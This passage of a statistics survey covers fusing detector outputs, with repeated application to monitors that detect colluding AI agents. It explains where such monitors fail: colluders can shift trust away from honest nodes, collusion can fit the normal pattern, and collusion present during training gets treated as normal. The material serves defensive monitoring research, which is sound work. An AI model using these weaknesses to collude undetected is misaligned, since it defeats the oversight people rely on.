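The OR and AND rules work less well as the network grows. With ten nodes of the kind just described, the OR rule raises a false alarm in 65 per cent of normal cases, and the AND rule detects only 11 per cent of anomalies. The engineer can compensate by making each node stricter or more lenient, but Viswanathan and Varshney report that both rules remain suboptimal for large numbers of nodes. Their result is for anomalies that affect every node. If an anomaly affects only one or a few, the centre may do better by using the highest local score than by counting alarms.

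The counting rule also ignores which nodes raised the alarms. Ciuonzo and Salvo Rossi observe that a target in one place should set off sensors close to one another, whereas false alarms should be scattered. Three alarms in one corner of a field are therefore stronger evidence than three alarms far apart, but the rule treats them alike.

### When the nodes are dependent

The local thresholds and the Chair–Varshney rule assume that the nodes' observations are independent given the hypothesis. Without this independence, a node that thresholds its own likelihood ratio may send the wrong message. Ann's likelihood ratio is always 1, so thresholding it cannot distinguish her yes votes from her no votes, even though the one-bit message the auditor needs is the vote itself.

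Tsitsiklis gives an example in which each reading is informative by itself. Two nodes always receive the same reading, which is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and higher readings point more strongly to an anomaly. Each node may send one bit. If one node reports whether the reading is in {1, 2} and the other whether it is in {1, 3}, the centre can work out the exact reading. Under threshold rules, each node can only report whether the reading is above some cut-off, and two cut-offs divide four readings into at most three groups. The centre then cannot distinguish, say, a 3 from a 4, which generally reduces accuracy if it has further evidence of its own to combine with the reading. The rule based on {1, 3} looks senseless as a local verdict because it groups the lowest reading with the second highest, and it works only in combination with the other node's bit.

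Allowing rules other than thresholds greatly enlarges the search for good rules. If each of two nodes has 20 possible readings, there are 21 threshold rules per node and 441 pairs to examine. Allowing any one-bit rule gives each node 2²⁰ possibilities, or about a trillion pairs. Tsitsiklis and Athans proved in 1985 that finding the best pair is *NP-hard*, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of readings, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The result holds even for two nodes, two hypotheses and one-bit messages. However, it concerns the worst case, and Tsitsiklis allows that improving one node at a time might work acceptably on practical problems.

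Dependence also makes the centre's error harder to predict. In *Distributed Hypothesis Testing with a Fusion Center*, Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar proved that the error then cannot be calculated from the marginal distributions of the messages alone, that is, from how often each node raises an alarm under each hypothesis. The centre also has to know how often the nodes raise alarms together.

Two one-bit messages have four possible combinations. The two nodes' separate alarm rates, together with the fact that the four probabilities add up to 1, leave one probability free. The centre's error can therefore vary even when each node's own rates stay the same. Suppose each node has Pd = 0.8 and Pf = 0.1, and the centre uses the AND rule. If the nodes are independent, recall is 64 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, so the error at equal priors is 18.5 per cent. If the nodes always miss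 the same anomalies but never raise a false alarm at the same time, recall is 80 per cent, the centre has no false alarms, and the error is 10 per cent. If they never miss the same anomaly but always raise their false alarms together, recall is 60 per cent, the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent, and the error is 25 per cent.

Thresholds can still work well when nodes' readings are dependent. Nguyen and colleagues simulated two nodes whose readings follow a Gaussian distribution with a correlation of 0.6, with or without an anomaly. The anomaly raises the average of each reading from −1 to +1. They divided each node's range of readings into intervals and tried every way of assigning the intervals to "alarm" and "silence". The best rules they found were thresholds. Each node's own likelihood ratio is still a good guide in this case because the anomaly shifts the readings without changing their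 correlation.

A centre that applies the Chair–Varshney rule to dependent verdicts counts the same evidence several times. Suppose three nodes with Pd = 0.7 and Pf = 0.1 all watch the same video feed with the same software, so that they always agree. Three alarms then provide no more evidence than one, and the true likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.1 = 7. The rule multiplies the three nodes' ratios and gets 7³ = 343. If one case in 100 is an anomaly, the centre will calculate odds of about 3.5 to 1 in favour of an anomaly when the true odds are about 14 to 1 against.

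Kam, Zhu and Gray adjusted the rule to account for dependence between local decisions in *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (1992). Their version adds correlation coefficients for every group of nodes, from pairs up to the full set, and reduces to the original rule if all the coefficients are zero. The number of coefficients under each hypothesis grows quickly, from four for three nodes to 1,013 for ten and more than a million for twenty.

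### Faulty and lying nodes

The discussion so far has assumed honest reports. Weighting makes the centre depend on its best nodes, and a dishonest operator can exploit that. If somebody rigs the warehouse camera to alarm constantly, a centre that still uses the old weights will declare an intruder every night. Under a majority vote, the false-alarm rate would rise to 28 per cent, but the system would still be of some use. If somebody rigs the camera to stay silent instead, recall falls to 42 per cent under both rules.

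Liars do the most damage when they know the truth and always report the opposite. Colluding agents are well placed to do this if the centre relies on their own reports, because they know whether they are colluding. Consider again ten nodes with Pd = 0.8 and Pf = 0.1, and a centre that requires five alarms.

| Lying nodes out of ten | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 94.4% | 3.8% |
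| 4 | 65.5% | 46.9% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 100% |

Two nodes that send false verdicts do limited harm, because the centre can still decide correctly even if some honest nodes are wrong. Five such nodes can trigger an alarm on their own when nothing is wrong, and during an anomaly the centre needs an alarm from every honest node to detect it.

The damage arises because the centre cannot tell which nodes are sending false reports. If a node were known to always report the opposite of its true finding, the centre could reverse that node's verdicts and lose nothing. If a node were known to report at random, the centre would give it a weight of zero. Viswanathan and Varshney describe one approach for nodes that each have an unknown probability of being jammed or defective. It uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a method of combining evidence that lets the centre discount a verdict without treating it as evidence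 for the opposite.

Faults also affect the choice between raw data and verdicts. *Fault tolerance in collaborative sensor networks for target detection* (Clouqueur, Saluja and Ramanathan, 2004) compared value fusion, in which nodes share their readings, with decision fusion, in which they share their verdicts. Decision fusion became the better method as the ratio of faulty to fault-free sensors increased. A one-bit message limits how far a single node can distort the result. Suppose ten thermometers report how far they are above the usual temperature, and the centre raises an alarm if the average exceeds 5°C. One broken thermometer stuck at +80°C adds 8°C to the average and sets off the alarm every day, whereas in a vote it would count for only one of the ten verdicts.

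This result is consistent with the optimality of the joint likelihood-ratio test, since a centre with a correct model of the faults would give almost no weight to the +80°C reading. Clouqueur and colleagues' finding matters when the centre has no such model, or when an adversary can choose false readings that are normal under the model.

One defence is to learn which nodes to trust, for instance by checking each node against the combined verdict of the others, as in the adaptive method described earlier. This can expose a node that fails independently, but it works much less well against nodes that collude to send false verdicts, since each helps to confirm the others. If three of five nodes collude to raise no alarm during anomalies, the centre will usually record an honest node's correct alarm as false, and over time it will shift weight from the honest nodes to the colluding ones.

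## Combining scores when the number of anomalous nodes is unknown

The Chair–Varshney rule works when the operator knows how much an anomaly raises each node's alarm rate. Often an anomaly affects only some of the nodes, and the operator knows neither which ones nor how strongly. In a group of a hundred AI agents, for example, two may be colluding, or fifty. The hypothesis that some nodes are affected is then composite, with a separate version for each possible group of nodes and strength of effect.

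Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues (2010), in *On combinatorial testing problems*, analyse a simple model of this situation. Each of n nodes has one local score, scaled so that normal scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Under the null, all the scores are independent and Gaussian. Under the alternative, the scores in some group G of k nodes have an average of δ instead of 0, and nothing else changes. For a particular group and shift, the log-likelihood ratio is

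log Λ_G = δs_G − kδ²/2

where s_G is the sum of the scores in G. If the centre knew the group, it would simply add up that group's scores and compare the total with a threshold.

### The best-fitting group and the average over groups

There are two standard ways to deal with an unknown group. The *generalised likelihood-ratio test* takes the group and shift that fit the data best:

Λ_GLR = maximum of Λ_G over all groups G and shifts δ

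The *averaged likelihood ratio* gives each group a weight π(G), with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the weighted average:

Λ_avg = sum over all groups G of π(G)Λ_G

Suppose four agents have scores of 1.6, 1.4, 0.3 and −1.0, and the centre is testing for a pair with a shift of 2. The best-fitting pair has the two highest scores, which add up to 3.0, so its ratio is e^(2×3.0 − 4), or about 7.4. The other five pairs have ratios below 1, which brings the average over all six pairs down to 1.5.

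The best-fitting ratio is inflated because the centre chooses the group after looking at the scores. Among 100 normal nodes, the highest score is typically about 2.5. If the centre considers each node on its own and also fits the shift, the generalised ratio is typically about 20 even when no node is anomalous. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 1 per cent requires a threshold of about 1,000.

The averaged ratio has no such bias. Its expected value under the null is 1, so it exceeds 100 in at most 1 per cent of normal cases. However, it requires the operator to choose the weights and the shift. Rose and colleagues suggest equal weights for all groups of two or more if the centre has no good estimates. With 100 nodes, about 96 per cent of these groups have between 40 and 60 members, so equal weights amount to assuming that about half the nodes are affected. An operator who thinks small groups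 are just as likely could instead give each group size the same total weight.

### The maximum, the gap and the sum

Rose and colleagues derive two simple statistics from the generalised test. One of them, Peak Suspicion, is the highest score, and it follows from assuming that exactly one node's score is raised. If node j has score s_j and its score is shifted by δ, the log-likelihood ratio is δs_j − δ²/2. For a positive score, this is largest at δ = s_j, where it equals s_j²/2, so the best-fitting node is the one with the highest score. Their alternative hypothesis involves a colluding group of at least two, but only one member's score rises. The other members don't affect the likelihood, so the statistic in effect tests for a single anomalous agent.

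Their other statistic, Deception Split, assumes that k agents all shift by the same amount and that k is known. It also allows the normal average to be unknown. For any group of size k, let D be the group's average score minus the average of the rest. Fitting the normal average and the shift gives

log Λ_G = k(n − k)D² / 2n

for positive D. The k highest scores give the largest D, so the centre needs to examine only that group. For two colluders among four agents, the log-ratio is D²/2. In the example, the top two scores average 1.5 and the other two −0.35, so D is 1.85 and the log-ratio is 1.71.

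If k is unknown, the centre repeats the calculation for each possible value of k and takes the highest log-ratio, which should not be replaced by the largest gap. In the example, the gap between the top three scores and the last one is 2.1, larger than the gap for the pair, but the log-ratio is only 1.65 because the comparison depends on a single low score.

The third simple statistic is the sum of all the scores. It gives the likelihood-ratio test when every node shifts by the same positive amount.

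A change that raises all the scores equally, such as a new kind of task on which every agent looks slightly more suspicious, raises the maximum and the sum but leaves the gap unchanged. Such a change therefore can't cause a false alarm in a test based on the gap, but the test also can't detect a group in which every agent is colluding to the same degree.

These derivations assume independent Gaussian scores. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that scores will not generally be independent, and that correlated scores would have to be reweighted using an estimated covariance matrix, as in the greenhouse example. The assumption matters most for the sum. If 100 scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, a threshold set for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate under independence produces false alarms in 24 per cent of normal cases. Such correlation does not raise the false-alarm rate of the maximum, and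 the gap cancels noise that all the nodes share.

### A few strong shifts or many weak ones

A test is *uniformly most powerful* if no other test with the same false-alarm rate has higher recall against any version of the alternative. The Gaussian model has no such test. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test for a shift in nodes 1 and 2 uses the sum of their scores, and the best test for a shift in nodes 3 and 4 uses the sum of theirs, so no single test is best in both cases. For collusion in general, Rose and colleagues say only that no uniformly most powerful test is known and that one probably does not exist.

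The centre might settle for a test that does best on average over all groups of a given size. Addario-Berry and colleagues show that this test is the likelihood ratio averaged over those groups with equal weights. Its formula contains both k and δ, so the centre would still have to know how many nodes are affected and how strongly.

For example, with 100 nodes and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is about 3.72 for the highest score and 23.3 for the sum.

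| Affected nodes | Shift of each | Recall of the maximum | Recall of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 42% | 4% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 13% | 20% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 4% | 57% |

Two nodes with a shift of 3 raise the expected sum by only 6, against a standard deviation of 10, but each has about a 24 per cent chance of exceeding 3.72. Fifty nodes with a shift of 0.5 raise the expected sum by 25, but hardly any of them reach 3.72.

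Addario-Berry and colleagues locate the transition at a group size of about √n, which is 10 for 100 nodes. Well below that size, the smallest detectable shift is of the order of √log n, and a test based on the k highest scores can detect shifts nearly that small. Well above it, the smallest detectable shift is of the order of √n/k, and the sum of the scores is nearly as sensitive as that limit allows. Near the transition, both tests in the table do badly. Raising an alarm when at least seven scores exceed 2 does slightly better for the ten nodes in the table, with a recall of 24 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 0.8 per cent.

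Knowing which groups of scores could be affected also helps. Suppose each score measures how unusually a pair of nodes interacts. A network of 100 nodes has 4,950 pairs, but if one corrupted node shifts the scores of all 99 of its pairs, there are only 100 candidate groups. According to Addario-Berry and colleagues' formulas for large networks, the smallest detectable shift is then somewhere between about 0.2 and 0.3. If any 99 pairs could be affected, the required shift would be roughly 0.7.

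If instead a group of colluders shifts every pair within the group, the best test may be too slow to compute. Addario-Berry and colleagues expected a fast test to be as hard to find as a fast solution to the hidden-clique problem of detecting an unusually dense group in a random network. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) revisits their examples to determine when fast tests can match the statistical limits.

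### Higher criticism

Counting the scores above a cut-off requires choosing the cut-off. Higher criticism tries many and uses the result that deviates most from what chance would produce. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, trace the idea to a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. In the story, a young psychologist runs 250 tests and reports that 11 are significant at the 5 per cent level, and a senior colleague points out that 12.5 would be expected by chance alone.

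The method starts by converting each score into a *p-value*, the probability that a normal node would score at least as high. At a cut-off α, about a share α of normal nodes have p-values below it. Tukey's statistic measures the excess in standard deviations:

HC(α) = √n × (share of p-values below α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

For the psychologist it is −0.4. With 20 significant results it would have been 2.2, and Tukey suggested treating values of about 2 or more as significant. Donoho and Jin take the maximum over a range of cut-offs. The statistic can change from rising to falling only at an observed p-value, so the centre sorts the p-values and checks each in turn. If p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest, it computes

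√n × (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)).

The next table gives the expected excess, in standard deviations, for two of the earlier cases with 100 nodes.

| Cut-off α | 2 nodes shifted by 3 | 50 nodes shifted by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

A strict cut-off suits the first case and a loose one the second.

Donoho and Jin prove that higher criticism is, in one sense, as good as a likelihood-ratio test that knows the share of affected nodes and their shift. They let n grow while the affected share is n^(−b), with b between ½ and 1, and the shift is √(2r log n). Reliable detection is then possible only if r exceeds

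- b − ½, for b up to ¾
- (1 − √(1 − b))², for b above ¾.

Higher criticism succeeds whenever r is above this boundary. The maximum succeeds only when r exceeds the second expression, whatever the value of b, so when b is below ¾ it misses some shifts that higher criticism detects. For a million nodes of which about 250 are affected, the formulas give a minimum detectable shift of about 1.7 for higher criticism and 1.9 for the maximum. Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, fails throughout this range because the noise from the many normal nodes hides the signal from the few affected ones.

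The strongest evidence of an anomaly can come from scores well above the size of the shift. In one simulation, 1,000 nodes out of a million have their scores shifted up by 2.04. About 20,700 scores should exceed 2.04 in normal conditions, and the anomaly should add about 480, an excess of 3.4 standard deviations. About 23 scores should exceed 4.08 in normal conditions, and the anomaly should add about 21, an excess of 4.4 standard deviations. The excess is larger at the higher threshold because raising the threshold excludes a much larger share of normal nodes than of affected ones.

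The theorem applies as n grows without limit, and convergence can be extremely slow. Donoho and Jin calculate the expected excess for one case in which detection must eventually succeed. With a million nodes the excess is 1.6, while the statistic typically reaches about 2.3 in normal conditions. With ten billion nodes the excess is 2.3, still below the 2.5 typical of normal conditions.

Higher criticism has another weakness in small samples, because the smallest p-value can make the statistic very large by chance. Among 100 normal nodes, there is a 1 per cent chance that some p-value is below 0.0001, which alone gives a statistic of 9.9. The threshold for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate must therefore be about 10 or more. An excess of 2.1 from fifty weakly affected nodes is unlikely to reach it, and the test behaves much like the maximum. Donoho and Jin recommend ignoring p-values below 1/n,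 which improves results in samples of moderate size. For a committee of four, however, this would discard every p-value below 0.25, including those of the most suspicious members.

### Subset scanning

Subset scanning computes a score for each possible group and reports the group with the highest score, so it identifies suspect nodes as well as raising an alarm. Kulldorff's 1997 spatial scan statistic searched for disease clusters inside circles on a map. Neill (2012) explains in *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection* that searching over groups is useful because a 20 per cent rise in fever cases at three hospitals, for example, may be too small to notice at any one hospital and may disappear in the city total.

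The score is again a generalised likelihood ratio. If case numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, a group with C observed and B expected cases has the score

F = C log(C/B) + B − C

when C is greater than B, and 0 otherwise. With 100 hospitals there are about 10³⁰ groups, far too many to check. Neill proves that it is enough to sort the hospitals by the ratio of observed to expected cases and check the top one, the top two and so on.

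Suppose hospitals A, B, C and D expect 20, 30, 50 and 100 cases and observe 30, 42, 55 and 95. Their ratios of observed to expected cases are 1.5, 1.4, 1.1 and 0.95, so the hospitals are already in descending order.

| Group | Observed | Expected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 2.16 |
| A, B | 72 | 50 | 4.25 |
| A, B, C | 127 | 100 | 3.36 |
| A, B, C, D | 222 | 200 | 1.17 |

The best group is A and B, and the centre found it by checking four groups instead of fifteen. Neill's proof starts with a group that skips a hospital with a higher ratio, such as A and C without B, which scores 1.50. Dropping C raises the score to 2.16, and adding B raises it to 3.36. In general, at least one of these two changes does not lower the score, so some group without gaps in the ranking must be the best.

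The same shortcut works for the Gaussian scores earlier in this section. For a given group size, the group with the highest scores has the largest sum, so with 100 nodes the centre needs to check only 100 groups, one of each size. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) uses two scans of this kind in a live monitor for AI agents.

Scanning and higher criticism are closely related. *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (2020) scans the units inside a neural network for signs that somebody has altered a recording to fool the network. Its score depends on how many units in a group have p-values below a cut-off. For any cut-off, the best group contains exactly the units with p-values below it, so the search, like higher criticism, amounts to going through the p-values in sorted order.

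The score above compares each group with its own expected numbers, whereas Kulldorff's statistic compares the ratio inside the group with the ratio outside it, much as the gap compares the top k scores with the rest. Neill reports that Kulldorff's statistic has low power when the affected region is large, because few normal locations are left for comparison.

A search over arbitrary groups can also pick out scattered hospitals that happened to have high case counts in the same week. Neill therefore restricts outbreak searches to groups of nearby locations, and reports that this detects outbreaks two days earlier than existing methods. Colluding AI agents need not be near one another in any comparable sense, so a monitor may not be able to restrict its search in this way.

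A scan picks the highest of many scores, so its threshold has to allow for the search. *Gaussian Process Subset Scanning for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Non-iid Data* (2018) describes the usual method. The analyst simulates data without anomalies many times, runs the full scan on each data set and records the highest score. For a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the threshold is the value that 1 per cent of these highest scores exceed. If the simulation realistically includes correlations between nodes, the threshold is also correct for dependent data.

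### Evidence gathered over time

A monitor that watches a group for weeks receives new scores every round and may need to raise an alarm in any of them. Repeating an ordinary test every round produces too many false alarms. If the test has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 rounds is 63 per cent.

Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s for two simple hypotheses. His sequential probability ratio test multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive observations. Like the two-sensor test described earlier, it continues until the product crosses one of two thresholds, raising an alarm at 1/α or declaring no anomaly at β. Its false-alarm rate is at most α, and its miss rate is at most β. For independent observations from a fixed distribution, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

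For Ann and Ben, each match multiplies the product by 1.8 and each difference multiplies it by 0.2. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the auditor raises an alarm if the product reaches 100 and clears them if it falls to 0.05. From the start of the test, eight matches in a row trigger an alarm and two differences in a row clear them. The test takes about 13 motions on average if they have a pact and about seven if they don't.

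Wald's test assumes that an anomaly is either present from the start or absent throughout. Suppose Ann and Ben make their pact after twenty motions. The test would probably have cleared them by then. If the auditor had kept multiplying anyway, ten matches and ten differences would have reduced the product to about 0.00004, and reaching 100 would take another 26 matches in a row.

CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, is designed for a change at an unknown moment. It keeps a running total that never falls below zero:

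C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + log Λ(x_t))

Here Λ(x_t) is the likelihood ratio of the latest observation alone. Evidence of innocence from before the change can't accumulate, so eight matches in a row always bring the total to at least log 100. But CUSUM does not limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, because two honest members will eventually match eight times in a row by luck, after 510 motions on average. The operator can choose only the average time between false alarms.

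Colluders may also collude only occasionally. Rose and colleagues point out that combining an agent's scores over time then raises the same difficulty as combining scores across an unknown number of anomalous nodes. The highest score so far is the best summary of an agent's history if it colludes rarely but with a strong signal, while the sum of its scores is best if it colludes almost constantly with a weak one.

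### Betting against the null

Modern sequential methods generalise Wald's test by treating it as a series of bets. The centre starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the null in each round. A bet multiplies its wealth by some non-negative number that depends on the next observation. Under the null, the expected value of this number, given everything seen so far, must be at most 1. The centre therefore cannot expect to gain unless the null is false. Ville's inequality (1939) states that, if the null is true,

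P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the centre stops betting as soon as its wealth reaches 100. Its expected final wealth is at most the one unit it started with. If it reached 100 with a probability above 1 per cent, its expected wealth would exceed 1. The bound applies over the whole life of the monitor, so the operator can check the wealth after every round without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

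Wald's likelihood ratios are one kind of bet, because their expected value under the null is exactly 1. An *e-value* is any non-negative quantity whose expected value under the null is at most 1. An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence, such as the centre's wealth, that remains an e-value no matter when the centre stops.

Betting can also handle a composite null. Honest colleagues often agree more than half the time, so suppose the auditor accepts that two honest members might match on up to 60 per cent of motions. A match can then multiply the wealth by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and a difference by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The expected multiplier is 1 for honest members who match 60 per cent of the time and less than 1 for those who match less often. An alarm now takes twelve matches in a row instead of eight.

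An auditor who doesn't know which pair to suspect can divide the initial unit among all six pairs and bet on each separately. The total is still an e-process under the original null of independent votes. Ann and Ben's account starts at one-sixth, so eleven matches in a row bring the total to 100 even if the other five accounts lose everything. Rose and colleagues' recipe for composite tests uses the lowest wealth across the hypotheses, which is the right choice when the hypotheses are different versions of the null. Using the lowest wealth across the candidate groups would make the monitor raise an alarm only when the evidence pointed to every group.

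### From suspicion scores to bets

Many detectors produce a suspicion score but no likelihood ratio. A *calibrator* can turn a p-value into an e-value. It is a decreasing function on the interval from 0 to 1 with an average of at most 1. Rose and colleagues favour one that Vovk and Wang proposed in 2021:

F(p) = (1 − p + p log p) / (p(log p)²)

A p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of about 4.5, and a p-value of 0.5 becomes about 0.64. The centre multiplies these e-values from round to round. This is safe because p-values from normal data are spread evenly between 0 and 1 or lean towards high values, which keeps the expected e-value at or below 1.

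A raw suspicion score has no such property. In their practical recipe, Rose and colleagues put the detection statistic itself into F, but high values of their statistics indicate collusion, whereas low p-values are evidence against the null. If the statistic runs from 0 to 1, this reverses the evidence. An honest group that scored 0.01 in every round would reach the alarm threshold of 100 after four rounds, while a colluding group that always scored 0.9 would lose about half its wealth each round.

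Subtracting the score from 1 fixes its direction but not its scale. If an honest group's reversed score were 0.1 in every round, each round would multiply the wealth by 1.26 and the alarm would sound after 20 rounds. Rose and colleagues say elsewhere that the conversion requires a suitably normalised statistic. They leave the implementation and testing of sequential detection to future work, so none of their reported results depends on this step.

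Their procedure is also meant to miss at most a fraction β of collusion cases if the monitor stops when its wealth falls to β. That requires the inverse of the wealth to be an e-process under the alternative, which F does not guarantee. If collusion barely changes the scores, the wealth shrinks almost as it does for honest agents, and the monitor will usually declare the colluders honest.

To obtain a valid p-value, the centre can compare the new score with scores from m honest groups. If j of those m scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is (j + 1)/(m + 1). With 199 honest groups, the lowest possible p-value is 0.005, which gives an e-value of 6.9, so reaching an alarm threshold of 100 takes at least three rounds.

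The honest groups must resemble the group under observation. The p-value must also remain valid given what happened in earlier rounds, and this condition can easily fail in conversations. If an innocent topic raises a group's score in one round, it will probably raise the score in the next. Multiplying the e-values from the two rounds then counts the same evidence twice. An operator who cannot model this dependence can treat each conversation as a single observation and bet once on it, but the alarm will then be slower.

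## Correlation-based detection and the relations between nodes

Correlation-based detection is designed for anomalies like Ann and Ben's pact, which change the relations between nodes but not their marginal distributions. Suppose two AI agents review the same requests and each approves half of them. A simple model gives each agent a hidden tendency for every request, a number that follows a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. The agent approves if the number is positive and refuses if it is negative. If the two agents' tendencies have correlation r, they give the same answer with probability

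P(same answer) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

We can see why by picking a random point from a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud that is equally wide in every direction. If two axes cross at the centre at an angle θ, and each agent's tendency is the point's coordinate along one of them, the correlation between the tendencies is cos θ. The agents disagree when the two coordinates have opposite signs, which happens in two wedges that together cover θ/π of the circle. For r = 0.5 the angle is 60°, so the agents disagree in a third of cases and agree in the rest.

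The approval rates stay at one half for every value of r, so adding up local scores does not help detection, as with Ann and Ben. Comparing the two sequences works much better. Over 100 requests, independent agents match about 50 times and agents with r = 0.5 match about 67 times. If the centre raises an alarm at 62 or more matches, its false-alarm rate is about 1 per cent and its recall is about 86 per cent.

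The centre can detect the coordination by adding up the approvals for each request separately. Independent agents produce two approvals for a quarter of the requests, one for half of them and none for the remaining quarter. Agents with r = 0.5 produce each of these results for a third of the requests. The average is one approval per request in both cases, but the totals are more spread out when the agents coordinate, so testing the spread is equivalent to testing for correlation.

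### Correlations in pairs and in whole groups

When nodes report numbers, the usual measure of their relation is the correlation coefficient, which divides the covariance of two nodes' readings by the product of their standard deviations. If n pairs of readings have an observed correlation r, Fisher's test computes

z = ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)) × √(n − 3).

For independent nodes with Gaussian readings, z has an average of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. A correlation of 0.2 over 100 rounds gives z = 2.0. This is below 2.58, the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent when the centre tests for both positive and negative correlation.

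Cosine similarity uses the same calculation as the correlation coefficient but does not first subtract each node's average. Suppose one thermometer reads 20, 21, 19 and 20°C on four days and another reads 20, 20, 21 and 19°C. Their cosine similarity is 0.998, because both series consist of numbers near 20, but their correlation is −0.5. Activation Alignment, the average cosine similarity between agents' activations, can be misleadingly high for the same reason unless the monitor first subtracts whatever all the activations have in common.

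Testing one pair at a time can miss a weak relation that extends over the whole group. The centre can instead test the full correlation matrix R. For Gaussian readings, the likelihood-ratio statistic for independence is −n log det R. The determinant det R is 1 when all correlations are zero and approaches 0 as some nodes become predictable from others. Suppose each of the six pairs among four agents has a correlation of 0.2 over 100 rounds. No pair reaches the threshold of Fisher's test, but the matrix statistic is 19.9, above its 1 per cent threshold of 16.8.

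Now suppose one pair has a correlation of 0.35 and the others have none. The matrix statistic is only 13.1, while Fisher's z for that pair is 3.6, enough for an alarm even after correcting for testing six pairs. As with the sum and the maximum of local scores, the better test depends on how widely the anomaly spreads.

Independence is often the wrong null, because normal nodes may already be related. If S₀ is the normal covariance matrix, S the observed one and p the number of nodes, the corresponding statistic is

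n(tr(S₀⁻¹S) − log det(S₀⁻¹S) − p),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. It is zero if S equals S₀, and positive if any variance or covariance has moved up or down.

However, a covariance matrix describes only pairs of nodes. Suppose two agents approve at random, and a third approves exactly when the first two disagree. Every pair is then uncorrelated, although any two of the decisions determine the third. The centre can find this pattern only by examining all three sequences together.

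### The subspace method

With dozens of nodes, the centre can learn the normal relations from past data. Lakhina, Crovella and Diot (2004), in *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies*, did this for two internet backbones, the European network of the operator Sprint and the American research network Abilene. The nodes in this case are the counters that record traffic on each link. A sudden surge between two cities crosses several links, but it is small beside the other traffic on each one and can be hard to see even by eye. The subspace method looks for it on all the links at once:

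1. Record the bytes on every link in each ten-minute interval for a week. This gives a table of 1,008 rows and 41 or 49 columns, depending on the network. Subtract each column's average.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the links vary most. Three or four components captured the vast majority of the variance, and the leading ones followed the daily rhythm of traffic.
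3. Go through the components in order until the data along one of them depart from the average by more than three standard deviations. Class that component and all later ones as anomalous, and the earlier ones as normal. Lakhina and colleagues ended up with four normal components in each data set.
4. Split each reading y into a part that the normal components can reproduce and a residual, y − PPᵀy, where the columns of P are the normal components.
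5. Raise an alarm if the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold. This is the Q statistic that Lazarevic and colleagues also used.

Suppose the traffic on three links normally rises and falls in the proportions 1 : 2 : 3, and a surge adds 30 units to each of the first two links. Step 4 removes the normal daily variation at any hour, along with the part of the surge that fits the 1 : 2 : 3 pattern. The residual is about 24, 17 and −19 units. To find the source, the method tries each route between two cities and picks the one that explains most of the residual.

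Lakhina and colleagues checked the subspace method against traffic records for each route, which the method did not use. They identified large surges in these records with two standard time-series techniques. The subspace method detected 21 of the 26 surges found by the first technique, with 11 false alarms in about 3,000 normal intervals, and 9 of the 12 found by the second, with 23 false alarms. After inspecting the false alarms, they judged most to be real surges whose size the time-series techniques had underestimated. The method also detected 93 per cent of the large artificial surges they added to the Sprint data and 90 per cent of those they added to the Abilene data.

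An anomaly that fits the normal pattern leaves no residual. In the three-link example, a surge that added traffic in the proportions 1 : 2 : 3 would go undetected. Lakhina and colleagues consider a perfect fit very unlikely, but they found surges of a given size harder to detect on the busiest routes, because traffic on those routes varies most and so has the most influence on the normal components.

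They also wrote that their scheme did not rely on any parameter settings. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, ran the original code on new data and found that the results depended heavily on how many components they classed as normal. For traffic grouped by entry router in Geant, a European research network, the share of alarms that were false varied between 3.1 and 15.8 per cent as the number of normal components went from two to six. For traffic grouped by incoming link, it rose from 9.2 per cent with six components to 31.6 per cent with eight. Using the three-standard-deviation rule to choose the number led to about three times as many false positives as the best choice in one case, and left no normal components in another.

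Ringberg and colleagues also found that a large enough anomaly in the training data adds so much variance that it shapes one of the first components, and the method then treats it as normal. A brief but drastic event in Geant went largely undetected for this reason. A monitor of AI agents would have the same problem if some agents were already colluding while it learned the normal pattern.

The 2007 study is not an exact replication, because it measured how varied the addresses and port numbers in the traffic were instead of counting bytes, and it classed alarms about very small flows as false. It also examined only the alarms, so it gives no estimate of how many anomalies the method missed. *Applying PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* examined why the method is so sensitive, and tried a version that uses relations between different measurements at a single router instead of relations between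 places.

### Fake participants in federated learning

In the backbone networks, a break in the usual relations between nodes is suspicious. In other systems, such as federated learning, the nodes should differ, and too much similarity is suspicious. Federated learning lets many participants train a shared model without revealing their data. In each round, every participant computes an update to the model from its own data and sends it to a server, which averages the updates. An attacker can register several fake participants, called sybils, to gain more influence over the average.

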